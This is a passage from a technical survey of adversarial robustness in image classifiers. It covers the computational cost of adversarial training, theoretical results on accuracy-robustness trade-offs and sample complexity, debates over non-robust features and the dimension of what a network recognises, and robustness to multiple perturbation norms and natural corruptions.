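The last factor is one minus the probability of the true class y, so the term matters most for old examples that fool the network again. It requires memory and one more evaluation per image, but no extra attack. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.84% to 49.79%, a gain small enough to need confirmation from repeated runs. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 21.98% to 24.24%, and clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points.

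A very large dataset seems to prevent much of the overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping, and their larger transformer was still better after 10,000 epochs than after 2,000. Its training data included 50 million generated images, so each appeared fewer than ten times, too rarely for the model to memorise many of them. This would also explain why adding generated images and removing the hardest photographs can both improve robustness, since generated images add variety while the model mostly memorises the hardest photographs.

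### The cost of training

Every attack step adds a gradient pass to each update, so training with the ten-step attack now common on CIFAR-10 takes 11 passes per update, compared with 8 for the attack Mądry and colleagues used and 2 for FGSM. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step update takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The figure is below 11 probably because the attack does not need the gradient with respect to the weights. According to Wang and colleagues, robust networks have taken 3 to 30 times as long to train as ordinary ones.

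Strong attacks seem to matter mainly towards the end of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet transformer first on images of 112 by 112 pixels and then briefly at the full 224 by 224. This took a quarter of the computation of full-resolution training and reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Training with one PGD step instead of three in the long first stage did not change the final robustness, but doing so in the second stage lowered it from 52.5% to 50.6%.

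Asante and colleagues, whose method attacks only the least stable part of each batch, measured 38.49% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they perturbed 20% of the images and 36.09% when they perturbed all of them. This is weak evidence that less adversarial training gives more robustness, because 36.09% is low for a network trained on fully perturbed data. Mahdi and colleagues got 45.83% from PGD training on a similar network under AutoAttack, a harder test than the 50-step PGD that Asante and colleagues used. Asante and colleagues' nominal network reached 83.46% clean accuracy, eleven points below Mahdi and colleagues' nominal network, which suggests that they stopped training all their networks too early.

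The reported savings are also uneven. Training time fell from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes on CIFAR-10 and from 36.6 to 16.0 minutes on CIFAR-100. The two datasets have the same number of images of the same size, so it is unclear why full adversarial training took about twice as long on CIFAR-100. Choosing the images can also take more time than it saves. In the same tests, a rival method that selected images by their margin took about 100 minutes, several times longer than perturbing every image.

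One-step training saves the most computation. RobustBench lists a network trained this way at 43.21% robust accuracy, less than a percentage point below the 2018 network, which is larger and was trained with seven steps. However, one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. Unlike robust overfitting, this affects even the training images. Monitoring accuracy under PGD can detect the collapse, and early stopping can recover the last checkpoint before it, but any computation after that checkpoint is wasted.

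Recent one-step methods are much more accurate but not always reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* describes a configuration that collapsed in about half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With a safeguard against weight drift, all four runs avoided collapse and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the best earlier one-step method. If half of all runs still collapsed, four in a row would avoid it by chance one time in sixteen, so the evidence for the safeguard is encouraging but thin. Only multi-step PGD training with weight averaging scored higher in the comparison, and it took several times as much computation.

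### Other budgets

Robust accuracy declines beyond a budget of 8/255, but a leaderboard at that budget doesn't show how quickly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for ten-step PGD training at four budgets on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 46.95% at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing.

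The ranking of methods can also change with the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the one-step method N-FGSM reached 22.68% robust accuracy, close to the 23.78% of PGD training. At 32/255, N-FGSM fell to zero, while PGD training reached 4.13% and another one-step method, designed to prevent this collapse, reached 3.46%. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest tenth of the CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at 8/255 but lowered it by 0.34 points at 2/255. MemLoss added 0.95 points of robust accuracy at 8/255 but only 0.33 at 12/255, where its main benefit was a 3-point gain in clean accuracy.

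High robust accuracy also does not mean that a network sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found this by comparing human judgements with those of robust ImageNet classifiers, including 17 from RobustBench.

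## Mathematical results and explanations

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unperturbed images than networks trained the standard way, and they still misclassify many perturbed images. Benchmark scores cannot show whether a better method would avoid either problem. To study this question, theorists have invented data distributions simple enough to analyse completely. Their theorems hold for those distributions, but apply to photographs only if photographs meet the same assumptions.

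### A provable trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is strong but imperfect, and d others are weak:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

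Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, independently of the rest. Take d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. A single weak feature then has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. With Φ(z) as the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, a classifier that predicts the sign of this average is correct with probability

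$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta}{1/\sqrt d}\right) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$$

Now give an attacker an L∞ budget of ε = 2η = 0.06. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta - 2\eta}{1/\sqrt d}\right) = \Phi(-3) \approx 0.1\%$$

The shift in each feature is much smaller than its noise. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

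No cleverer classifier escapes, because the attacked weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to one class while their weak features come from the other. In clean data these conflicts make up 5% of cases, and the strong feature is wrong in all of them. Under attack they make up 95%, and the strong feature is right. The classifier sees the same kind of input both times. Let s be the share of conflicts in which it sides with the weak features, e its error rate on clean inputs without a conflict, and p = 0.95. Then

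$$\text{clean error } \delta = p\,e + (1-p)(1-s), \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = (1-p)\,e + p\,(1-s)$$

Each term on the right is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term in δ, so robust accuracy cannot exceed pδ/(1 − p), or 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The same model shows why adversarial training works. A weight w on a weak feature raises the average score of the correct class by wη, but lets the attacker subtract wε, which is at least twice as much. Adversarial training removes such weights, which nominal training keeps. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a soft-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with η at least 4/√d. Nominal training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. More data would not help,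 because the proof assumes complete knowledge of the distribution.

Some of these effects also appear with real images. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, the nominally trained classifier gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label was below a certain threshold. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with nominal training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% as the perturbation budget used in training rose to 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With very few training images, however, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

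The theorem depends on two conditions: no robust feature predicts the label correctly more than 95% of the time, and noise in the weak features makes the classes overlap. It also depends on the norm. Shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 is a change of length 6 in L2, while reversing the strong feature takes a change of only 2, so the weak features together are more robust than the strong one against an L2 attacker.

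### Whether real image classes overlap

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the smallest L∞ distance between any two images with different labels in each of four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as dog and bird.

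| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within training set | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the perturbation budget, so the boxes around images of different classes do not overlap.

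Yang and colleagues proved that if any two classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust to every perturbation of size less than r. It assigns an input to whichever class has the nearest member. A perturbed cat image is less than r from the original and more than r from any image in another class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on perturbation size. They concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data.

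The proof is sound, but it concerns all possible images of each class, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but it matters more than they allow. Data drawn from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the trade-off provably holds for that distribution. With 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 random examples are almost certain to differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, which is far more than twice the budget of 0.06. Inputs with thousands of noisy features nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them, so wide L∞ separation in a sample is weak evidence about whether the classes overlap.

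Their experiments on training are more persuasive. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 99.8% on its training images and 83.5% on test images. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. An unavoidable overlap between classes would not by itself produce such gaps. Adding dropout to TRADES training with β = 6 raised accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy. Adding dropout to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but left robustness about the same. Some of the lost accuracy can therefore be recovered, though the experiments do not show that all of it can.

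### How much more data robust learning needs

A network can fit its training images robustly and still fail on new ones if it was trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, calculated how many examples are enough in a simple model. Each class is a cloud of points around a centre, +θ for one class and −θ for the other. The vector θ has d coordinates of typical size 1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

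In this model, one labelled example is enough for ordinary learning. The linear classifier with weights w = yx, the example x multiplied by its label y, almost certainly has an error rate of at most 1%. The noise in each weight may be larger than the signal, but over many coordinates the signal adds up and the noise largely cancels out.

An attacker prevents this cancellation. The average score of the correct class is about d, and an L∞ attacker can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights from one example, that sum is roughly dσ, most of it noise. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n, so the attack fails once εσ/√n is small enough. Since σ² can grow like √d, the number of examples must grow like ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this is sufficient, for budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, and nearly necessary:

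$$n \ge C\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust error} \le 1\%, \qquad\quad n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust error} \approx 50\%$$

The second bound holds on average over randomly chosen centres and for every learning algorithm, however much computing it uses. The number of examples needed grows with the square of the budget and the square root of the number of features. Because C and c are unspecified constants, the formula can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 ought to contain. The lower bound holds even if the attacker doesn't react to the classifier, because one fixed shift for each class is enough to cause the errors.

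The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the form of the data as well as the number of features. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary learning, but a robust linear classifier needs a number of examples that grows almost in proportion to d. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying removes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a similar rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. On SVHN, clean accuracy stopped improving with more training images well before robust accuracy did.

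This theory agrees well with the later benchmark results, in which training on millions of generated images raised robust accuracy more than any other change. Clean accuracy also rose, which the trade-off theorem gives no reason to expect. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different data. An accurate and robust classifier exists in the model of Schmidt and colleagues but is hard to learn, whereas no such classifier exists in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

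### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* took the idea of weak features from the trade-off model and looked for them in photographs. Here a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, with average zero over the dataset. For labels ±1, it is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

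$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. According to this account, an adversarial perturbation changes patterns that help predict the class but that people do not notice. Different networks learn the same patterns from the same kind of data, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another.

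The main evidence is a relabelling experiment. For each training image, the team chose another class as a target, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", and the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. The team then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

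| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is the 43.7% accuracy in the last row. If every training image of a dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns only from the visible content will classify real dogs as cats and get every test image wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% therefore means that the network learned a good deal from the perturbations.

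One objection is that the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that such traces could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. They are less likely to explain the fixed-target result, where the much stronger visible features counteract them.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for perturbations that fooled one CIFAR-10 network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the correct answer. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on the chosen network but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the network trained on them was only 2.5% accurate on correctly labelled images, so it had learned nothing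 useful from them.

He also built a dataset in which the only real feature is very robust. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Brightness runs from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The original team replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features cause all adversarial examples, only that fixing bugs in a network will not remove the examples those features do cause.

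Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a network from different random starts and compared the copies' average prediction before and after each successful attack. If the prediction hardly changed, they counted the attack as a bug peculiar to the original network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks at a budget of 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255. The method assumes that anything the copies share reflects the data, which is plausible but not certain.

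Adversarial training helped against both kinds. The average L∞ perturbation needed to change the shared features rose from 0.013 to 0.051. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 83.2% of images correctly, so bugs rarely caused errors at small budgets either. The ordinary network classified 3.7% correctly.

If non-robust features cause most of a network's vulnerability to attack, ordinary training should produce a robust network once those features are removed from the training images. The 2019 team tested this by constructing images that matched the originals only in the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust classifier. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the same method gave 42.2% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial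 training gave 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks still changed shared features, which suggests that the network had learned new non-robust features from the filtered images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful non-robust features are. Features that worked well for ordinary classification were of little use to networks trained without labels, for instance by filling in missing parts of an image. Li and colleagues therefore see non-robust features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. This weakens the claim that they are as real as any other feature of the data, but not the claim that classifiers trained in the usual way rely on them.

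### Arguments that adversarial examples are inevitable

All these accounts leave room for a robust classifier, at least for some data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used geometry to argue that for some problems none can exist. Their proof begins with an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle has the shortest boundary of any shape with the same area. Take any region that covers at least half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The points within distance ε of that region, measured along the surface, cover at least

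$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this is everything except about one part in seven million.

If the classifier assigns at most half the sphere to a class, it assigns at least half to other classes. Nearly every point on the sphere is therefore within ε of a point where the classifier's answer would be wrong for that class. The proof uses no property of the classifier, so no training method can avoid this result, provided that the class itself is spread widely over the sphere.

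Images fill a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. For a class that takes up at most half the cube, Shafahi and colleagues proved that a random image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the cube. With U = 1 and ε = 1.74, the L2 length of a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, the probability is almost exactly 1. But the bound says nothing once U exceeds about two billion, and real classes are far more concentrated than that. If the images of a class kept each of their 3,072 values within half of its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits.

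For L∞ attacks, the same formula is uninformative at 8/255 even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues derived a tighter version that helps when a class takes up a very small part of the cube, as at least one class must when there are a thousand. They too concluded that vulnerability depends mainly on how the data are distributed, not on the number of dimensions. Their theorem is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues because classes can be far apart only if they are highly concentrated, and the inevitability bound doesn't apply to such classes.

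A related argument makes an assumption about noise instead of images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the isoperimetric inequality to normally distributed noise. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise in each value has standard deviation 0.1, at least half of the copies must lie within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. The noise has moved each copy much further, by about 5.5. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study of classifiers that separate two concentric spheres, also traces adversarial examples to a small rate of ordinary error. On this view, defence is possible but requires classifiers that make far fewer mistakes.

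*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of convolutional network with random weights. These networks have not been trained to detect patterns that predict a class, so non-robust features cannot explain their vulnerability.

### The dimension of what a network recognises

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the inputs that a network would confidently place in a class, including those that resemble no photograph. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c:

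$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to c, and D is the number of values in an image, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from the set, they started with an image of uniform random noise and followed the gradient that raises the probability of c, clipping every value to between 0 and 1. They stopped as soon as the probability passed 0.9, and repeated this up to a million times.

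They measured the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, …, λ_D along the cloud's principal axes:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

If k axes have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. It underestimates the dimension of high-dimensional sets, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

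The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave a similar result, even when a meaningless string of letters replaced the class name. Salvatore and colleagues describe the mismatch with human perception as exponential because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

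They propose that a set of such high dimension fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. To make this precise, they modelled the set as a filled ellipsoid of dimension d with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\!\Big(0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of its radii. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and each of those directions adds that amount. The second term is the distance still to cover in the other d directions, and it vanishes if the ellipsoid is large enough. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. That is a large drop, but a squared distance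 of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of an 8/255 perturbation. The model thus illustrates the trend without accounting for the small size of adversarial perturbations.

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, using robust accuracies from RobustBench. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, still far above the value of 10 for photographs, and the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. A smaller study of ImageNet networks found the same trends.

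Samples from ordinary networks look like noise. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and their classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, no sample was recognisable, and every class had a participation ratio of at least 1,397.

These results are correlations across networks that also differ in size, training data and loss. None of the networks was trained to lower the dimension, so the study cannot show that lowering it would make a network robust. Adversarial training might instead cause both the lower dimension and the robustness, since it moves decision boundaries away from the training images.

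Dimension and distance from noise may also be linked by construction, so they cannot be treated as independent evidence. Every sample starts as noise, and an ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change, so its samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the figure reported for the ordinary network. However, a check that started from photographs gave similar distances. The 90% confidence threshold could also account for some of the difference in dimension. Robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks are often over 95% confident, so the threshold selects a more extreme set of inputs for robust networks.

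### Which explanations conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that it may not be possible, while Yang and colleagues argue that it is. The human labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests an answer in between. Some perturbations of 8/255 changed what an image showed, so classes overlap in places, but this happened too rarely to explain most of the errors that robust networks still make. A shortage of data, as in the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, can account for more of these errors and is compatible with either view.

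The non-robust features explanation is compatible with the linearity argument. In the trade-off model, a linear classifier sums thousands of weak signals, so an attacker's small changes to each signal also add up. Some adversarial examples may come from bugs and others from non-robust features. The evidence rules out only the claim that one of the two causes all adversarial examples.

Salvatore and colleagues present dimension as a rival explanation to non-robust features, because robust networks shrink the whole set of inputs they recognise and don't just ignore particular patterns. But ignoring weak patterns could itself shrink the set, because the network then needs a larger change before it classifies noise as a cat. Training a network directly for a lower dimension, without adversarial examples, and then attacking it would help to separate the two explanations.

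## Perturbations and tasks the training did not cover

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures how a classifier handles one kind of perturbation on one task. It doesn't show whether the classifier withstands other attacks, copes better with blur or snow, or has features that are useful for a new task. Results on photographs also don't show how well adversarial training works on other data. The word "robust" can describe all of these, so they are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

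### Attacks of another kind

An L∞ attacker changes every pixel slightly. An L1 budget limits the total change, so an L1 attacker usually does best by changing a few pixels a lot. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist both attackers. They used the trade-off model of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. Reversing the weak features takes a change of only 0.06 in each, but that totals 600 in L1. Reversing the strong feature takes a change of 2 in either norm.

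Give the L∞ attacker a budget of 0.06 and the L1 attacker a budget of 2. The L∞ attacker takes inputs of class +1 and makes their weak features look like those of class −1. The L1 attacker takes inputs of class −1 and reverses their strong feature. Both end up with the same kind of input, in which the strong feature usually reads +1 and the weak features are typical of −1. Since the correct answer is +1 in one case and −1 in the other,

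$$\text{error}_{L_\infty}(\text{class }{+1}) + \text{error}_{L_1}(\text{class }{-1}) \ge 1$$

The same holds with the classes swapped, so the two error rates average at least 50%, no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker bound for L∞ noise and rotations, because a small rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

They then looked for the same conflict on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budget was 4/255, the L1 budget was 2000/255 (about 7.8), and the spatial attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Some networks trained on two kinds of perturbation, with either both adversarial examples of each image or only the one with the higher loss. The table gives union accuracy, the share of 1,000 test images that a network classified correctly under both attacks.

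| Training | L∞ and L1 | L∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| L1 only, or rotation only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both examples | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Worse example | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The bottom row gives the lower of two scores, one for each network trained on a single attack and tested on that same attack. Training on both attacks gave a score about five points lower, a much milder conflict than in the theoretical model. Training on L∞ alone gave little protection against other attacks, but the network trained on L1 alone kept 53.4% accuracy under the L∞ attack.

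An attacker can also combine two attacks by spending a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. Mixing two norms does not help against a linear classifier. If the full attacks lower the score by a and b, the mixture lowers it by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. Mixing L∞ and L1 helped only a little against the CIFAR-10 network, lowering its accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing L∞ noise with rotation did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

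On MNIST, training against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks together gave a network that resisted all three types of attack on only about 50% of images, partly because of gradient masking. The network had learned the same kind of threshold filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their network, which output zero for any pixel no brighter than ε. L1 and L2 attacks can brighten a black pixel past ε, which an L∞ attack cannot, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD does not find this change. Only gradient-free attacks exposed the weakness. Gradient masking can therefore occur even when training uses many attack steps.

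Later methods have improved union accuracy slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduced MSD, which tries a step in each norm at every iteration of the attack and keeps the most harmful one. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains on the worse of two adversarial examples from different norms and penalizes differences between the network's predictions on them. With a small network on CIFAR-10 and budgets of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, union accuracy was 44.6% for RAMP, 44.0% for plain training on the worst example, and 43.9% for MSD. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

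Larger networks reach higher union accuracy. Jiang and Singh fine-tuned the WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench lists at 65.87% L∞ accuracy, and its union accuracy reached 53.3%. Training it to resist the other norms lowered its L∞ accuracy by about 11 points, to 54.7%. On ImageNet, their best union accuracy was 29.1%.

The choice of budgets can also change how methods compare. E-AT, a method that uses less compute and trains only on L1 and L∞ examples, had 42.4% union accuracy at the budgets above, two points below RAMP. When the L2 budget was raised from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT fell to 25.5% and RAMP to 37.1%. The gap widened because L2 attacks had become the most damaging and E-AT had not trained on them.

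Two studies from 2026 report further gains. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on the statistics of the network's weights to RAMP and reports the highest union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, train one network against L1 and another against L∞, then join them by a curve through the space of weights:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_\infty, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

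Here θ₁ and θ_∞ are the weights of the two networks, and training adjusts only the bend ω. Networks near either end of the curve are most robust to perturbations in the norm at that end, while those in between do better against L2 perturbations. Zhang and Wang take several networks from the curve and use a small router to select among their layers for each input. They leave out networks that are very weak against perturbations in any one norm, because an attacker could steer the router towards them. On CIFAR-100, union accuracy was 2.37 points higher than with the best earlier method they tested, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet it was 2.13 points higher.

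Evaluation in a single norm hides weaknesses to attacks in other norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models in several norms and found that worst-case accuracy was on average 23.5 points below the L∞ figure, with L1 attacks the most damaging. According to *MultiRobustBench* (2023), trends found with one known attack, such as those for network size and additional data, may not hold for several attacks.

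No list of attacks is complete, so researchers also test on attacks that none of the tested networks trained on. Jiang and Singh used six, each optimised to cause errors. These attacks change a few pixels, add fog, add snow, add striped noise, stretch the image, or alter its JPEG encoding. The table compares versions of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The column for natural corruptions covers ordinary blur, noise and weather effects that no attacker has optimised.

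| Training | Natural corruptions | Unseen attacks, average | Unseen attacks, union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 78.2% | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| L2 | 77.2% | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| L∞ | 73.4% | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| Several norms (RAMP) | 75.5% | 50.9% | 26.1% |
| Method for natural corruptions | 91.1% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

Training on several norms generalized to unseen attacks better than training on one, but the size of the gain is uncertain. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) reports that training on the worst example from several norms nearly doubled union accuracy on unseen attacks. In Jiang and Singh's tests, the same method raised that accuracy only from 19.1% to 24.4%.

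Results are similar for fixed patterns laid over an image. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs, half of them covered by semi-transparent coloured shapes. The networks became more robust to shapes in new arrangements but not to shapes in new colours. Six people who sorted masked photographs into ten classes were over 93% accurate even with the most opaque masks. Zimmerli and colleagues call this adversarial fine-tuning, but the masks were not computed using the network, so the method is closer to ordinary data augmentation.

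One response is to keep retraining a robust network as new types of attack appear, as in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025). Another is purification, which cleans the input before it is classified. According to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), purification generalises better than adversarial training to unseen types of perturbation, but adversarial training holds up better when only the attack algorithm changes. The advantage of purification is less certain because the measured robustness of earlier purifiers fell sharply under better attacks.

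### Blur, noise and weather

Natural corruptions are not designed to fool a classifier, so they rarely hit its weakest point, but they can change pixel values by far more than 8/255. The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply corruptions such as blur, noise, snow and JPEG compression at five levels of severity.

Adversarial training is not the best preparation for natural corruptions. In Jiang and Singh's comparison, the method designed for them beat every adversarially trained network by at least 12 percentage points. It classified 91.1% of corrupted images correctly, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 87.19% on clean images for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Part of the gap therefore comes from the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, because a network that misclassifies a clean image will seldom classify a blurred version correctly. But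 the network trained for corruptions had 0% union accuracy under the six attacks, so success on natural corruptions is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

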